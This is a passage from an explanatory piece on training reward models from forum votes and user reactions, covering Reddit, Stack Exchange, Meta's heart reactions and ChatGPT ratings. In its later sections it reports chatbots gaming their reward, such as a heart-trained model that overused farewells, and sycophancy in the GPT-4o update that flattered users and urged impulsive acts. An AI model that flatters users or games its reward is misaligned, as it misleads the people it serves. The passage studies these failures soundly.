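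The simplest approach would be to label the higher-scored comment in every pair as preferred. But early comments tend to score higher because more people see them. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scored comment was also the newer one, or if both appeared in the same second. The winner then had no head start. (One line of the dataset's description states this rule backwards, but the surrounding explanation and the recorded time differences make the direction clear.)

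In one example from the dataset, someone on r/askculinary has been taking raspberries apart with tweezers, has ten pounds of them to get through, and asks for a better way. One reply suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that loosens the tissue in fruit. The other explains that raspberry stains fade. According to a copy of the dataset's description on DagsHub, a site for sharing data, the enzyme reply appeared two seconds after the other and scored 2.05 times as high, so the pair counts. A reward model should surely learn to prefer the enzyme reply, but if that reply had appeared three seconds sooner, it would have been the older of the two and the rule would have excluded the pair.

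The rule discards many pairs. Suppose a thread has comments posted at 9:00, 9:20 and 10:00, with scores of 40, 60 and 12. The rule keeps the pair formed by the first two comments because the later one scored higher. It discards both pairs that include the 10:00 comment because that comment scored lower than the two older ones, even if readers did find it useless.

Keeping only pairs in which the newer comment won could also create a new bias. If long comments take longer to write, the newer comment in a pair might be the longer one 60% of the time. The longer comment would then win 60% of the remaining pairs, even if length had no effect on votes. A reward model could learn to treat length as a sign of quality when it only indicates that a comment was posted later. The timestamps of ordinary threads could show whether longer comments do tend to be posted later.

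The dataset also leaves out comments that nobody upvoted. Each comment needs a score of at least 2, including the automatic point from its author, and each post needs at least 10. Every pair therefore compares a comment voters liked with one they apparently liked more, and the model is not trained on comments the community rejected. Stanford warns against using the data to reduce harm, because the dataset was not designed to include the toxic content a model would need to learn from.

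### What the timing rule leaves in

A newer comment has had less time to collect votes, but more people may still have seen it. Suppose one comment appears at 9:00 and another at 9:30, just before the post becomes popular. The newer one happens to get two quick upvotes and moves to the top. By evening, 1,000 people have seen it and 400 have seen the older one. If 5% of viewers upvote each comment and nobody downvotes, the newer one has 50 upvotes and the older one has 20. The pair satisfies the timing rule, so the newer comment is labeled as preferred even though readers upvoted both at the same rate.

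Herding can widen the gap, since later readers see that the newer comment is ahead. The dataset's description acknowledges this, citing the earlier experiment with planted votes, and says that users voting independently might have produced different labels. It adds that models trained on these labels may not suit settings where people vote without seeing scores. The timing rule also can't correct for unequal turnout. In the earlier example, a comment that half its readers liked outscored one that 70% liked. That pair would pass the rule whenever the higher-scoring comment was newer.

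Stanford also cautions that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

SteamSHP-XL, a model trained by the dataset's builders, picks the labelled winner in 72.8% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also trained on a second dataset, of people's choices between chatbot answers. The builders warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do badly on an unrelated one, which suggests that it picks up local tastes. But the test labels come from the same kind of votes and the same rule as the training labels, so learning which comments attract attention early would raise a model's accuracy just as learning what people approve of would.

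### Turning Stack Exchange votes into scores

Stack Exchange votes come with an extra piece of information, because the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, combines the two in one formula:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

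Answers with a negative vote total get a score of −1. The researchers drew two answers with different scores for each question, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs. They also made 1.1 million pairs from Reddit by labelling the comment with more upvotes as better, and they don't mention adjusting for posting time.

On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 upvote to 3 raises an answer's score as much as going from 63 to 127, which keeps a few very popular answers from dominating the rest. Acceptance by the asker adds one such increase, roughly equivalent to doubling the upvotes, so it counts for about two upvotes on an obscure answer and about a hundred on a popular one. *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring* (2024) uses the same kind of scale and also adds a bonus for accepted answers.

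*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule that subtracts downvotes from upvotes and counts acceptance as one more upvote. The two rules can disagree, as in these invented examples of answers with no downvotes.

| Answer | Logarithmic score | *WorldPM* score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 upvotes | 3 | 5 |
| 10 upvotes | 3 | 10 |
| 11 upvotes | 4 | 11 |
| 7 upvotes, accepted | 4 | 8 |

On the logarithmic scale, answers with 5 and 10 upvotes tie and can't form a pair, while answers with 10 and 11 can. The accepted answer with 7 upvotes beats the one with 10 under the logarithmic rule but loses to it under the other rule, so a reward model would learn opposite preferences between these two answers from the same votes.

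Still, models clearly learn something from Stack Exchange votes. Wang and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate errors, and the larger ones also got better at recognising correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. When the team used the result to help train a chatbot, the chatbot's scores on internal tests rose by 4% to 8%.

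The models did not steadily improve at predicting people's subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that some tests of these preferences reward style, such as longer answers, while their larger models were more neutral about style. There is better evidence that models learn from votes which answers are correct than that they learn what people approve of.

The choice of forum made a large difference. The researchers trained the same model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of three sites and tested it on choices that visitors to Chatbot Arena made between AI answers. The Stack Exchange version agreed with the visitors 62.8% of the time, the Quora version 60.2% and the Reddit version 55.1%, which is not much better than guessing. Reddit's poor result may partly reflect the advantage older comments have in collecting votes, because the researchers drew the pairs at random from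 answers with different net votes. It may also reflect Reddit users' taste for jokes, which few people want from a chatbot.

Training on votes can also fail for reasons unrelated to who voted. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) describes a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes that scored AI-written answers drawing on relevant evidence lower than answers to a different, related question. Both answers in each training pair replied to the same question, which is probably why the model didn't learn that an answer should be relevant.

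### Does a bigger margin mean more certainty?

Most of these labels record only which comment won, so a score of 101 beats 9 in the same way that 15 beats 14. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, tried to use the margin as well. For comments with scores v₁ and v₂, they estimate the probability that people prefer the first as:

probability = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

They set c to 1, which works like giving each comment one extra vote. Scores of 101 and 9 then give a probability of 0.91, scores of 14 and 9 give 0.60, and scores of 15 and 14 give 0.52. Ordinary training would use a target of 1 in all three cases. The formula that converts rewards into probabilities gives 0.91 when the two rewards differ by about 2.3, and 0.52 when they differ by less than 0.1. No finite difference gives exactly 1, so training toward that target keeps pushing the rewards further apart.

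The estimate treats the votes as if 110 people had each chosen one of two comments, but Reddit users vote on each comment separately, and the two may have had very different audiences. Suppose 5% of viewers upvote each of two equally popular comments and nobody downvotes. If 2,000 people see one and 160 see the other, they get 100 and 8 upvotes. Reddit's automatic point raises the scores to 101 and 9, and the method assigns a 91% probability to a preference that doesn't exist. With ten times the traffic, the probability would be 92%. Cho and colleagues also treated Reddit's net scores as vote counts, although net scores hide disagreement.

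The researchers tested the method by adding it to *direct preference optimization*, which trains a chatbot on pairs without building a separate reward model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained chatbot's answers with those of the same chatbot before this training. On general instructions, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters won 33% of comparisons after ordinary training, 55% after training with vote margins, and 52% after training that assumed a 30% chance of error in every label. Most of the improvement on this model therefore came from treating the labels as uncertain, and only a little from knowing which had narrow margins. On a smaller model, using margins added about one percentage point, which could be chance.

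An example in the paper shows that a margin can make a doubtful label less certain without correcting it. Someone asked why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. The best answer scored 6,018. A comment that mentioned the uneven spread of nerves and told the reader to search for "human homunculus" scored 21, and one that explained how hair absorbs heat and holds cooler water scored 9. Cho and colleagues consider the comment about nerves engaging but less clear, and suspect that such comments often do well on Reddit. Their method still labels it as better than the one about hair, but with a probability of 0.69 instead of 1.

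Evidence conflicts on whether wide vote margins make better training data. The Stanford team got higher accuracy on most r/askculinary test pairs by training only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score. They also limited each post to five pairs, which may explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and found little overall effect. Agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors stayed between 62.3% and 63.1%, whether the training answers were one or two votes apart or more than ten. The narrowest margins gave the worst result on a second benchmark and the best on a third. Margins would have little consistent effect if they mainly reflected traffic, but these benchmarks may also be too unlike a forum to show the benefit of a clear preference.

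### Learning from what a community accepts

*Density-Guided Response Optimization*, described earlier, avoids the problem of margins because it ranks answers without using votes. Patrick Gerard and Svitlana Volkova published it in March 2026. Given a post, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the responses to them. It then scores the new response by its average closeness to that collection:

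density = (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N) / N

Each K is close to 1 if the new response resembles an earlier one and close to 0 if it doesn't. The response with the higher density counts as the one the community prefers.

Gerard and Volkova checked these choices against votes in the Stanford dataset. The table shows how often each method picked the comment that voters favoured. The last column is for SteamSHP-XL, which learned from labelled pairs.

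| Subreddit | Density | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

Density did better than guessing in every subreddit and almost matched the trained model in r/askhistorians, where moderators enforce strict standards for answers. It was more accurate on pairs with a larger ratio between the scores. But the earlier responses all came from the Stanford dataset, so each had already received an upvote. The test also measured success by votes, so it can't show whether density tracks approval better than votes do.

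The researchers then used density to train models for communities without labelled pairs, including eating disorder support groups and Russian-language groups that document conflict. They used other language models to judge the responses, having compared those models' judgments with human experts' on 200 examples. In only 54% to 58% of comparisons, the judging models preferred the density-trained model's response to that of a model that simply imitated the community's writing.

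Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance reflects "the values of those who are most able or willing to participate" and is not the same as endorsement. Lurkers and people who have left contribute nothing to the measure, although a model trained on it may affect them. A community's harmful habits also count as accepted, and a coordinated group could flood a forum to change what looks normal. The researchers therefore advise against using the method across a whole platform, or in small, polarised or fast-changing communities.

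Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from a related test in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*. They trained models on answers written by people, then measured how much more likely each response was under those models than under an ordinary chatbot. This measure of human-likeness only weakly predicted the votes in the Stanford dataset. Among responses of similar length, it performed at chance or worse. The two measures are different enough that both results can be right, but length may also explain part of density's success.

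In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave popular answers more weight in training. An answer with a standardised vote score of s had a weight proportional to e^(λs), where λ sets the strength of the effect. If three answers have scores of 1.2, 0 and −1.2, equal weighting gives each a third of the total weight. With λ at 1, they get about 72%, 22% and 7%.

Giving popular answers extra weight made the models better at predicting which of two unseen answers had won more votes, but worse at predicting what people write. The models moved away from the forum's descriptive norm and towards the injunctive norm suggested by its votes. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the answers to each question, none of 40 trials improved the prediction of votes as much. Votes therefore follow patterns that a model can learn from text, though the experiment can't distinguish patterns of approval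 from patterns of attention. Yuan and colleagues call these votes human preferences, as Gerard and Volkova do, so researchers were still using forum scores as a substitute for people's judgment in 2026.

### Verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole

On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with codes such as YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"). The highest-voted comment after 18 hours determines the official verdict, so a little early luck can decide the outcome. If a YTA comment has 400 points and three NTA comments have 300, 250 and 200, the verdict is YTA, although the NTA comments have nearly twice as many points in total.

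Datasets built on the forum don't all use that verdict. Scruples, which Lourie, Le Bras and Choi released in 2020, has about 32,000 posts and 625,000 judgments from comments, so it measures the opinions of commenters, not of people who only vote. Delphi, a 2021 model from the Allen Institute for AI that answers moral questions, used pairs of actions from Scruples, but hired workers, not forum users, judged which action in each pair was worse. Anthropic's researchers left r/AmItheAsshole out of the Reddit pairs in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* because it overlapped with Commonsense Morality, a dataset they later used to fine-tune their models.

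Researchers now also use the forum's consensus to test chatbots for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues gave chatbots posts from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the chatbots sided with the poster about half the time. Some of those verdicts may not reflect what most readers thought, but a great many would have to be unrepresentative to explain such a high rate. Posts with the opposite verdict can help separate sycophancy from moral disagreement, because a sycophantic chatbot would side with those posters too, while one whose morals differed from the forum's would condemn some of them.

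### Which distortions reach the model

Random label reversals that don't depend on what the comments contain largely average out in training. If a share e of the labels is reversed this way, a true preference of p appears in the data as p + e − 2ep. With 20% of labels reversed, an 80% preference appears as 68%. The model becomes less certain but still ranks the comments correctly. Distortions linked to content, like the one described earlier from in-jokes with enthusiastic fans, don't average out.

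Experiments have shown that early votes and page position change scores, and training on upvotes has produced a model that favoured irrelevant answers. Reward models plausibly also learn the effects of herding, exposure and unequal turnout, but this has not been demonstrated. None of the studies above trains one model on ordinary votes and another on independent judgments of the same comments.

Such an experiment would need a forum's cooperation. Researchers could take several thousand comments with their normal scores, then ask a random sample of the forum's readers, including those who never vote, to judge the same comments in random order with the scores hidden. They would train one reward model on each set of labels and compare both with the judgments of a separate group of readers. They could measure how much of the distortion the model trained on ordinary votes had learned by checking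 how much higher it rated jokes, long answers and early comments than those readers did. Training a third model only on pairs that satisfy the Stanford timing rule would show how much of the distortion the rule removes.

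## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions?

Chatbot developers can collect reactions to their own chatbot's answers, so they don't need a forum's votes. Users normally don't see earlier votes on an answer, and no ranking gives one answer a bigger audience than another, so herding and position bias matter much less. Turnout is still unequal, though. Developers can also train the chatbot to produce whatever gets more reactions, which may not be what most users want.

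### Meta's heart model

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to react with a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on these hearts. The researchers chose hearts because the reaction was clearly positive, common enough to collect in bulk, and correlated with people coming back. Hearts were most common when people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing. People often used them to end a chat warmly.

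The researchers built a training set of one million examples. Each contained a message from the chatbot, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label of 1 if the message got a heart or 0 if it didn't. A random million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers sampled more of the messages with hearts to make them 10% of the set. This is like keeping every message with a heart and one in 111 of the others. This sampling multiplies every message's odds of a heart by 111, so it doesn't change which messages look most likely to get one.

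A language model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the labels. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Meta then used its predictions as one of three rewards for training a larger chatbot. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from models trained on the judgments of paid annotators. In each round, the chatbot wrote four responses to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely.

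### Silence as a negative label

A user who likes an answer and moves on produces the same label, 0, as one who hates it. If only people who like a message send hearts, the model is learning to predict a product:

chance of a heart = chance that the user likes the message × chance that a user who likes it reacts

Suppose 60% of users like a companion chatbot's reply and 1% of those users give it a heart, while 90% like an answer about spreadsheets and 0.05% of those give it a heart. The companion's reply then gets hearts from 0.6% of users, and the spreadsheet answer from 0.045%. A perfect predictor of hearts would score the companion's reply about 13 times as high, although a smaller share of users liked it.

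Differences between topics have a limited effect on Meta's method, because training compares responses to the same prompt. A bigger problem is anything in a response that makes people more likely to react without making them like it more. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people tend to react as they leave. A model trained on these labels can learn to favor goodbyes.

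Users also rarely send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it should refuse. The heart model therefore gave some proper refusals low scores. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Other methods, such as the one in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), avoid counting silence as disapproval by estimating how likely people are to react.

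### What the 0.95 correlation shows

Han and colleagues first checked whether the model could forecast hearts. They took ten versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, and had the model score each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave its responses hearts. Ten versions is a small sample, but the low end of a 95% confidence interval would still be about 0.8, so the model is clearly good at forecasting hearts.

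High scores don't show that a version satisfied most users, because the scores and the outcome both come from people who react. The correlation would be just as high if silent users disliked the versions that earned more hearts.

The same limit applies to the live test of chatbots trained on the heart model, in which Meta randomly assigned users to one of three versions. The version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with none, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Per million responses, the three versions received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts, so even with the larger weight, nobody knows how users felt about the other 998,720 responses.

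The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million responses. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and hearts.

The link between hearts and retention is the best evidence that hearts reflect more than a habit of clicking. Han and colleagues counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

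These differences are small. If a user has a 30% chance of staying, 8% higher odds raise it to about 32%. For someone who received ten messages on the first day, sending one more heart raises their share of hearts by 10 points. The researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot that day, but people who arrive enthusiastic may both send more hearts and stay longer. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training a chatbot to earn hearts makes people stay, and the paper doesn't report retention for the versions trained that way.

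### What the chatbot learned to do

The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
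| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because reward scores have no natural zero. Converting differences in reward into preferences is more informative. A drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, so the loss is real but modest.

Training on hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone. Its responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. The rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

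Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, the version with the smaller weight answered a greeting as if the conversation were over. The version with the larger weight overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone typing gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

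### Are paid annotators more representative?

Meta argues for using hearts on the grounds that the usual alternative, paying annotators to compare answers according to written guidelines, isn't representative either. Annotators judge answers to other people's questions, and the guidelines reflect the developer's priorities. Someone who asks for help with a message to a sister knows better than any annotator whether the draft sounds right.

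Annotators also disagree with one another. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, in which three annotators judged which of two responses was more engaging. A model trained on such judgments picked the preferred response about 71% of the time when all three agreed, but only about 60% when the researchers used the choice of one annotator selected at random.

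Annotators do have an important advantage. They judge every answer they are given, so nobody has to guess what their silence means. To test whether reactions to single responses could replace comparisons, Meta's researchers took a public dataset of paired responses, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But every label in that test came from a real judgment, so the result doesn't show that a missing heart can be treated as a bad rating.

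### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones involving memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

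A modest change in weights could make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main reward scores the honest answer 1 point higher, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Neither of OpenAI's two statements on the episode gives the real weights or reports a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs.

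In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models' behaviour. The change may therefore have been to add a separate reward based on these ratings, rather than to start using them. The company said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the update. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The measures in its user tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If these ratings reward flattery during training, they will probably also make a flattering model look good in testing.

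### Unusual raters or ordinary users?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could favour flattery for two reasons. People who rate answers may like flattery more than other users do, or be more likely to click when they receive it. Or most users, including those who never click, may prefer a flattering answer at the moment they read it.

The remedy depends on whether the users who rate responses are unusual in rewarding flattery. If they are, OpenAI could have discovered the problem by asking a random sample of users. If nearly everyone rewards flattery, training on perfectly representative ratings would produce the same sycophantic chatbot, and the company would have to ask users a different question, such as whether the advice still seemed good a month later.

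Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond people who click. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that a version called "HH" internally won OpenAI's tests because users returned to it more often, according to The Decoder's summary. People can return without ever rating an answer, but a minority who return much more often can also raise the average.

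Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI models, argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just described a business idea wants to hear that it's good. If that is the cause, most users would be prone to rewarding flattery.

On the other hand, some users care much more than most about an agreeable personality. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o entirely in February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported that some of them were protesting. The protests don't show whether such users also rate more answers, but if they do, they will have a disproportionate influence on the thumbs data.

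Data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, show that people who rate answers often approve of responses that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a language model to find conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a user's theory that they were being followed, or by writing all of a user's messages in a dispute with a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

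Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values and had often said they regretted it. Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect harm that users notice during the conversation, but not harm they are unaware of or discover later.

This finding can't settle which explanation is right either, because every rating came from someone who chose to rate. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The researchers also warn that the mix of raters may have changed between late 2024 and late 2025. As a chatbot makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they haven't become more common overall.

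These ratings also do not necessarily determine how Claude behaves. The researchers tested a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit risky responses. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not reduce the rate of risky responses or raise it much.

To separate the two explanations, a company could ask a random sample of its users, including people who never rate answers, to choose between pairs of flattering and plain answers. If the sample preferred the plain answers but habitual raters preferred the flattering ones, the problem would be who rates the answers.

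### Why Meta limited the role of reactions elsewhere

Nie and colleagues worked on AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. They decided these models were unsuitable as direct rewards and relied mainly on trained annotators instead.

They found four problems with training on reactions. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to clarifying questions but often gave one to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a chat, when compliments and good wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could score well by recognising the activity without judging the answer. A reaction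 could also reflect the user's mood from earlier in the conversation.

Meta still used its predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help choose which responses to include in training data. This limits the damage, because the chatbot isn't trained to push those predictions higher. Meta kept pursuing popularity even while relying on annotators, since the project's goal was to increase engagement and the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were.

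Rewards based on annotators can also fail, as happened with one version, V12. On a reward model trained on user conversations, V12's answers scored higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team then decided to keep such win rates below 65%.

### Reading the next message

People also react in words. They may thank the chatbot, correct it or repeat a question it failed to answer. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used these replies, rather than clicks, to train reward models. The replies came from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

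In a sample of 10,000 replies, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Meta's hearts, by contrast, can record only praise. How satisfied users seem can therefore depend heavily on which kind of reaction a developer collects.

The researchers used a language model to sort replies into five levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit praise. They left out most neutral replies instead of counting them as negative, but kept about 12,000 that were close in both topic and time to a positive reply, reasoning that the user was probably satisfied throughout. The final dataset had about 186,000 examples.

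Some of the complaints were about proper refusals. The researchers corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. In tests of the smaller of their two reward models, the corrections raised its accuracy at preferring a refusal when a request was unsafe from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer when a request was harmless from 97% to 72%. A small group of complaints can have a large influence on how cautious a reward model is, and correcting them can make it too cautious.

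The larger model scored 69.7% on a test of whether reward models can ignore style and pick the correct answer, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model that Peng and colleagues tested. It did worse than most of the conventional models on another common benchmark. When training sets were the same size, those drawn from ten times as many users consistently produced better models. This is a good reason to limit how much data comes from any one person, though doing so doesn't make the users who comment representative of those who don't.

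The method leaves out many people's opinions. It used only conversations in English and Chinese. When the researchers checked some of the neutral replies by hand, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, so someone who is content and moves on usually contributes nothing. The method also counts some follow-up questions as signs of satisfaction, although a person may ask one because the first answer was confusing.

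No message follows the last answer in a conversation, so it can't be labeled from the user's reply. The user may have left because the answer solved the problem or because it was useless. In either case, Meta's method labels the answer 0 unless the user sends a heart, and WildReward omits it.

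## Do reactions match what people say when they are asked?

Researchers can find out what silent users think by asking them. Several teams have asked people which image they prefer, who is to blame in a quarrel or which tweets they want to see. They then compared the answers with scores, comments or rankings from the same platforms.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, raters judge the same items that people voted on, and the researcher assigns items to raters, because raters who choose their own tend to pick things they feel strongly about, just as voters do. Raters also shouldn't see the vote scores, and the researcher should know which population the raters come from. Otherwise, a mismatch between ratings and votes may only show that the two groups have different tastes.

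Hiding the scores matters even for moral questions. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Each judged two dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and said how confident they were. Some then learned what share of the forum's commenters agreed with them, without seeing any arguments, and everyone judged the dilemmas again.

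People who saw the split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of their judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that only labelled the dilemma's topic. The figure was 27.3% for people who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. If raters can see a score, their answers will partly reflect it, so comparing the two will make scores look more accurate than they are.

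### GuessTheKarma

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to compare Reddit scores with people's stated preferences. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, with their titles, then said which one they preferred and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The guess was there mainly to make the game fun. Players saw the scores only after they had answered.

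In early 2017, 2,660 people compared images within 400 pairs from eight subreddits, making 20,674 choices in total. The average pair received about 50 judgments, but pairs from r/photocritique received about 23 each and pairs from r/OldSchoolCool about 69.

In 68% of pairs, most players preferred the higher-scored image, with a margin of error of 4.6 points. Guessing would have given 50%. View counts from Imgur, which hosted many of the images, predicted players' preferences about as well, at 64.7%.

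Scores predicted players' preferences better when the two images' scores were further apart. When an image from the top 5% of its subreddit was paired with one from the bottom half, most players preferred the higher-scored image in nearly 90% of pairs. Scores were significantly less accurate when both images were in the top 5%, and Glenski and colleagues conclude that differences within the top quarter mean little. The 90% figure is imprecise because they had few pairs with very different scores.

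Some of the mismatches are probably due to chance. Individual players preferred the higher-scored image only 54% of the time, and players agreed strongly with one another in only about a tenth of the pairs. Suppose that 54% of all possible players preferred the higher-scored image in every pair, so that the score was always right. The majority in a group of 51 players would still pick the lower-scored image about 28% of the time, so the score would appear to be about 72% accurate, not far from the 68% in the game.

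Many of the mistakes involved pairs that people liked almost equally, and the scores would probably have done somewhat better against the preferences of a much larger group. But chance can't explain every mistake, because the score was sometimes wrong even when nearly all the players agreed.

Glenski and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to herding, ranking and page design, but differences in taste may also have contributed. Many players came from a subreddit about web games, and only 28% of those who answered a questionnaire said they paid attention to the subreddit whose images they were judging. The images had been posted to Reddit between 2008 and 2015. Players correctly guessed which image had scored higher 60.6% of the time, more often than they preferred that image, so they seem to have known that Reddit's votes didn't always match their own taste.

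Scores matched players' preferences better in the smaller subreddits. This fits the explanation based on ranking, since a post in a small subreddit competes with fewer others and is less likely to disappear before anyone sees it. But with only eight subreddits, the pattern could easily have another cause.

The game could also be used to compare voters with other readers. In the questionnaire, 63% of players said they voted on Reddit posts and 30% said they didn't. If the two groups preferred different images, that would be direct evidence that voters' tastes are unusual. Glenski and colleagues published their data but compared groups of players only on accuracy.

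These results are less favourable to scores than Stoddard's earlier analysis of voting records, which had no independent judgments to check against, but more favourable than a YouTube study by Figueiredo and colleagues that Glenski and colleagues describe. In that study, six to ten online workers chose between two videos. The workers did not reliably agree on which video was better, even when one had far more views. When they did agree, the video they preferred almost always had more views.

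### What this means for preference data

Many pairs in preference datasets resemble the pairs for which scores were a poor guide in the game. The Stanford dataset, for example, consists of comparisons between comments that voters liked. Keeping only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other might not solve this problem, because comments with scores of 1,000 and 2,000 could both be in the top 5% of their subreddit, where scores were least informative in the game.

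A better filter might use each comment's rank within its subreddit. In the game, scores were reliable when the images were more than about 60 percentile points apart, such as the 95th and 30th percentiles. A filter with that threshold would discard most pairs. The reward model would learn to tell popular comments from unpopular ones but get little training in telling good comments from excellent ones.

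The evidence also comes only from images, which people can judge at a glance. A text answer takes longer to read, and it can be popular but wrong. In the Stack Exchange tests described earlier, Wang and colleagues found little overall benefit from wider gaps in votes.

The game can't show how well scores work among unpopular posts, because the researchers left out pairs in which both images were in the bottom half. Early testers had found these pairs too hard to guess. Luck may also matter most for these pairs, since many low-scoring posts never had much of an audience. The near-90% result shows that the most popular images usually deserved to beat the unpopular ones, but the bottom half may still have contained some images that people would have liked very much.

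### Outsiders judge r/AmItheAsshole

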